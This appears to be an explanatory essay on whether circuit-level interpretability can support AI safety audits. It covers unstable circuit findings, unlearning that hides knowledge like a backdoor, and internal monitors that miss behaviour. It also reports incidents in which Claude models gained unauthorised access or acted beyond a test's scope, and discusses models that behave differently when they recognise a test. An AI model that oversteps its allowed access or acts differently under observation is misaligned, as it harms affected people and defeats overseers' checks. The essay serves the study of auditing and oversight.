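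One of the seven discovery objectives crashed, which left 15,840 combinations of settings. In 8,279 of them, no circuit met the threshold rule. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, and a fixed program turned it into a short statement of which layers dominate the circuit and how large it is. Mahale then calculated how often two settings lead to different statements:

flip rate = 1 − [ sum over statements of *n*(*n* − 1) ] / [ *N*(*N* − 1) ]

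Here *n* is the number of settings that produce a given statement and *N* is 7,561. The flip rate was 73.2%. The settings produced nine different statements, so the highest possible flip rate was about 89%. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the settings, described a distributed circuit in the early layers. The second most common, from 28.5%, described a sparse circuit in the late layers.

Mahale proposes that a provider file a statement only if at least 80% of the defensible settings agree on it, or 90% or 95% under stricter rules. The IOI statements fall far short of these thresholds. Even the simplest version, which was written for people affected by a decision and had only two possible wordings, differed in 39.5% of pairs.

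| Comparison | Pairs of statements that differ |
|---|---|
| All settings | 73.2% |
| Settings with the same evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Circuits of the same size | 27.5% |
| Circuits of the same size, with statements that name only the layers | 27.1% |
| Random circuits of the same size | 42.3% |
| Random circuits of the same size, with statements that name only the layers | 38.2% |

The evaluation metric made the largest difference of the seven choices. Standardising any other single choice lowered the flip rate by about 3 percentage points or less. Circuit size, which results from those choices, mattered more than any of them. When size is held fixed, statements based on the circuits are more consistent than statements based on random circuits, so the circuits carry some information about the model.

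The 27% figures combine results that vary widely with circuit size. The circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges, more than a third of the total, all led to the same statement. Among circuits of each smaller size, between 34% and 58% of pairs led to different statements. But Mahale's results imply that about 87% of the disagreements between circuits of equal size come from circuits with only ten edges. These circuits chose the right name about 51% of the time, hardly better than guessing, so an auditor who tested them for faithfulness would reject most of them. The flip rate among circuits that a careful auditor would accept could therefore be higher or lower than 27%.

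Different circuits might also work alike, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found on their copying task. Mahale checked whether pairs of circuits got the same examples right and found almost no agreement beyond chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement). We'd expect that from circuits that are guessing, but kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, including sizes where accuracy reached about 95%, so the larger circuits weren't interchangeable either.

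Reporting the percentage of a circuit's components in early, middle and late layers would remove some of the disagreement, because naming only the dominant layers can give opposite results for two nearly identical circuits. It wouldn't remove disagreements caused by the choice of ablation method or corrupted prompts. The study covers only one small model and one task, but Mahale plans to replicate it on Pythia-160M.

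### Showing that a mechanism is absent

To rule out a mechanism, an auditor has to account for everything the circuit leaves out. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. Suppose a circuit keeps 1,000 of them, and we know that each of the others changes the logit difference by at most 0.001 when ablated alone. If all those effects add up in the same direction, the total is

(32,491 − 1,000) × 0.001 ≈ 31.5 logits

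The model's logit difference on IOI is about 3.6. Together, the discarded edges could in principle shift it by many times that amount, enough to reverse the answer, even though each edge looks negligible. To guarantee that together they contribute no more than a tenth of the logit difference, we'd have to show that each one contributes less than about 0.00001.

That calculation assumes the effects of individual edges are additive. The true limit may be lower if it counts the same effect more than once for edges in sequence, and higher if some edges can replace one another.

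The bound shrinks a great deal if the small effects are unrelated to one another. Suppose each discarded edge adds or subtracts 0.001 with equal probability. The typical total depends on how strongly the signs are correlated:

typical total = 0.001 × √( *n* × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] )

where *n* is 31,491 and *r* is the average correlation between two edges.

| Assumption about the discarded edges | Total effect |
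|---|---|
| All push in the same direction | 31.5 |
| Average correlation of 0.01 | Typically 3.2 |
| No correlation | Typically 0.18 |

An average correlation of 0.01 makes the typical total almost as large as the whole logit difference. A correlation that small is hard to rule out, and components trained together to predict the same text are unlikely to be fully independent.

A better approach is to ablate all 31,491 edges at once, as an ordinary faithfulness test does. The auditor should look at the largest change on any prompt as well as the average, because a tail that contributes 5 on one prompt in 10,000 and nothing on the rest contributes only 0.0005 on average.

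Even a perfect measurement covers only the prompts in the test. If *n* randomly chosen prompts show no misbehaviour, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. After 10,000 clean prompts, the rate could still be 0.03%, or 300 cases a day for a model that answers a million such prompts daily. This limit applies only to prompts of the kind tested. Edges that contribute little on ordinary questions could be the main mechanism for a behaviour triggered by a particular date or phrase. A formal proof could cover every possible input, but it would have to account for errors from the unexplained parts of the model, and short proofs have failed to do this even for very small transformers.

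Gaps in coverage have already affected an investigation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other incident as serious. This search examined records of behaviour, not circuits, but a search of a model's internals can also miss cases if it leaves out relevant inputs.

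### The argument that interpretability can't rule out deception

*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) argues that current research approaches won't produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems, with or without interpretability. Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks researchers can find evidence for or against a particular hypothesis about a model, but that it's extremely hard to prove a model has no deception circuit, because researchers can't easily tell whether they have missed one.

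Nanda still thinks the work is worthwhile as one layer of defence among several. How much an extra layer helps depends on how often it catches models that the others miss. Suppose behavioural tests miss 10% of deceptive models and an internal test misses 30%. If the failures are independent, 3% of deceptive models get past both. If the internal test misses every model that the behavioural tests miss, the combined miss rate stays at 10%.

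In the LessWrong discussion of Nanda's post, some commenters mentioned uses for interpretability other than proving that a model lacks deception or dangerous capabilities. One suggested that it could help convince other people that a model is deceptive, once someone has caught it. A single well-tested circuit could be enough for that. Another proposed using interpretability to check whether a model's written reasoning matches the reasoning that led to its answer. This also requires evidence about particular cases rather than the whole model.

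A more ambitious reply is that auditors don't need to find a deception circuit. If a model stores facts in a simple way, researchers could build a detector for statements that contradict what the model believes. Every intentional lie would trigger the detector, whatever mechanism produced the lie, so if it never triggered, auditors could rule out lying without searching the tail for an unknown mechanism. However, the detector would have to work for every relevant belief, and a model can also mislead people by leaving things out. Shone and Dunlap also found that facts are usually spread over many neurons, which is discouraging for a simple detector.

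One commenter argued that even a method that worked 99.999% of the time would leave people delegating parts of their oversight, which can go wrong in other ways. This objection applies to relying on any automated check, whether it uses graded or hard circuits.

### Removing a capability

Developers can seldom remove an unwanted behavior by deleting single parts of a hard circuit. In the ordinary EAP-IG circuits that Senthil Kumar used for comparison, the median share of edges whose removal lowered accuracy by at least 5 percentage points was zero. Deleting a whole circuit can also impair unrelated tasks, because circuits for different tasks often consist largely of the same MLP blocks.

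Retraining a model to concentrate a behaviour makes that behaviour easier to remove. Senthil Kumar condensed four behaviours into small circuits, then removed each circuit and left every other edge in the retrained model active.

| Behaviour | Accuracy with all edges | Without the condensed circuit | Without the same number of random edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 99% | 52% | 98% |
| Subject-verb agreement | 74% | 22% | 62% |
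| Continuing a repeated sequence | 100% | 0% | 96% |
| Completing a docstring | 100% | 0% | 97% |

Guessing would score 50% on IOI. The other edges in the retrained model evidently couldn't do the task instead, at least without further training. But these behaviours are simple and have a clear right answer, whereas dangerous knowledge may consist of many separate facts. Condensing also made the models worse at predicting other text, raising perplexity on an unrelated dataset by a median of 9%.

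Developers more often try to remove dangerous knowledge by *unlearning*, further training meant to make a model forget it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined publicly available models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity facts. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Where the unlearning generalised, it seemed to work like a backdoor, a mechanism that changes a model's behaviour when a particular kind of input appears.

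Testing a model's answers can't show whether a hazardous capability has been removed or only suppressed. Suppose a model's knowledge adds 4 to the logit of a hazardous answer. One method deletes the components responsible, so they add 0. Another leaves them in place and trains a new component that subtracts 4 whenever the topic comes up. The total is 0 in both cases, so both models pass the test. A graded account that includes the sign of each contribution would show 0 in the first model, and +4 and −4 in the second. A search for a circuit that produces the hazardous answer would probably find nothing in either model, since neither gives that answer.

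Hidden knowledge is easier to restore than removed knowledge. In the second model, later training would only have to weaken one component, which could happen during ordinary fine-tuning on another subject. In the first, the training data would have to teach the facts again. To test for this difference, auditors could take 200 forgotten facts that don't imply one another, retrain the model on 100 of them, and ask about the other 100. If accuracy on the second hundred recovers, the knowledge was still in the weights, because the retraining could not have supplied it. Failure to recover is evidence of removal, but a different kind of retraining might still succeed.

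### When later training moves a mechanism

Developers often continue to train a model after someone has studied it. Reviewing earlier work, Senthil Kumar notes that fine-tuning can change which heads are involved in a circuit while preserving what the circuit does, and that it can outdate earlier findings about where a behaviour is located. Auditors who rely on a circuit found before fine-tuning may therefore examine the wrong components.

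Training can also change how widely a behaviour is spread. An earlier study cited by Senthil Kumar found that fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, spreads a behaviour's contribution scores over more edges. By contrast, Senthil Kumar found that supervised fine-tuning on example answers reduced the effective number of edges carrying a behaviour to 0.76 of its starting value in 23 of 32 cases, and the resulting circuits were about half the size of those in the original models. Senthil Kumar's own reinforcement learning experiments were inconclusive, so we don't know whether the type of training or the choice of tasks explains the difference.

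These shifts are easy to miss with a hard circuit. Suppose a head contributes 2 before fine-tuning and 0.6 afterwards, while hundreds of small components take up the other 1.4. With a threshold of 0.5, the circuit still includes the head and excludes the small components, so it looks unchanged even though most of the head's contribution has moved. Comparing the contribution scores from before and after fine-tuning would reveal the change.

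The functions of individual neurons may be more stable than the circuits they belong to. Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in the original training. They studied models that researchers had deliberately given hidden or unwanted behaviours, and compared each neuron in the fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning. The comparison helped an auditor find those behaviours from the weights. The auditor doesn't need a list of the neurons in a circuit, because they can rank all neurons by how much each one changed.

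An audit finding about a circuit should therefore name the exact version of the model. After further training, auditors can start by repeating the old ablations, which takes little work and will often reveal a change. If the results are the same, they still have to check whether training has created a new mechanism elsewhere.

### Watching a model in use

Auditors can also monitor a model's internal activity while people use it. If they have identified a hard circuit, they might watch only the few components it contains, but this fails if the behaviour can occur without them. In the earlier model with 5 heads and 200 small components, the heads contribute 6 to the logit difference and the small components contribute 4. If the heads are inactive on some input but the small components are active as usual, a monitor that watches only the heads reads zero, even though the model still gives the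 answer with a logit difference of 4.

A graded monitor would add up all 205 contributions and read 4, but it would also pick up more noise. If each reading has an independent random error of 0.1, the total error is typically about 0.2 for the five heads and 1.4 for all 205 components. Watching only the strongest components can therefore be better when they are active, and a developer could run both monitors.

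A graded score still needs a cutoff, because someone has to decide when to investigate. Suppose 10 in every million conversations involve serious misbehaviour. A monitor that catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations would raise about 10,000 false alarms. With a higher cutoff, it might catch only five but raise 100 false alarms. The right cutoff depends on how harmful a missed case would be and how many conversations people can review, not on where a circuit ends.

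Shone and Dunlap tested monitors made of selected neurons. These generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. However, auditors may not have examples to train a classifier on for a behaviour they haven't yet seen.

### What internal evidence has done in recent audits

Finding objectives that a model doesn't reveal has become its own research topic. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, a study by Anthropic researchers and others, among that year's work. Developers have since used internal evidence to assess released models, but they mostly get it by reading or changing a model's internal activity, without first finding a circuit.

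Auditors can use interpretability tools to check whether a model is aware of being tested, since it might then behave better than usual. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic assessed this for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge model scored the evidence from 1 to 10. In 43% of transcripts, the score was 6 or more, meaning that the internal readouts connected awareness of a test to a particular choice the model made. This was up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

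The 43% comes from applying a cutoff to a graded score, so a transcript with a score of 5 counts the same as one with a score of 1. cheema's main objection, however, is that the percentage doesn't measure how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made the behaviour better or worse. To find that out, researchers have to intervene on the model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Anthropic researchers who steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to weaken its awareness of being tested. *Steering* means adding a chosen pattern to a model's activity to make a concept stronger or weaker. It can show what the awareness does without identifying the components that produce it.

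A readout can also be wrong or incomplete because of choices made in designing the tool that produces it, regardless of where a circuit's boundary is drawn. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the *Jacobian lens*, which translates activity in a middle layer into concepts that people can read. It estimates how a small change in that activity affects later layers and averages the result over many positions in text. Some positions give noisy estimates, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey grouped similar activity and mostly discarded the groups that gave poor readouts. The new version showed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably.

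Investigators also have real misbehaviour to explain. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. These runs are enough to establish that the model can misbehave, but why it did so is still an open question. A circuit could help answer it if researchers can build matched prompts on which the model behaves well.

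Claims that a model is safe are harder to support. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) says that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", meaning that its models probably have no serious unwanted aims that show up across most situations. The report bases this on experience with earlier models, adversarial training experiments, an analysis of how the company trained the models, and an alignment assessment. Some of this support is weaker than the claim, since the training evidence makes hidden misalignment only "somewhat unlikely". The report also accepts that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that some misalignment may appear only in contexts that are hard to find.

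*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and included no new circuit analysis. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR's estimate doesn't rest on evidence that a harmful mechanism is absent, and it will get weaker as models improve.

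Examples in the internal version also led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to block or redact their review, but they report that it redacted nothing and that their conclusions didn't change.

The two best-known interpretability teams have moved away from complete accounts of a model's mechanisms. Nanda and colleagues explain that Google DeepMind's team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering in 2025 to work directly on practical safety problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic in December 2026. The Anthropic team had long tried to break models into interpretable components and describe how those interact, which is close to the aim of circuit research. It now focuses on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, including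 finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and monitoring misalignment that a model doesn't put into words.

The change partly reflects a judgement that full explanations are hard to obtain, but Lindsey also gives reasons unrelated to circuits. Recent incidents have created a need for investigations, and newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes their written reasoning less complete. The change therefore doesn't prove that circuits are useless for audits. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, though Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.
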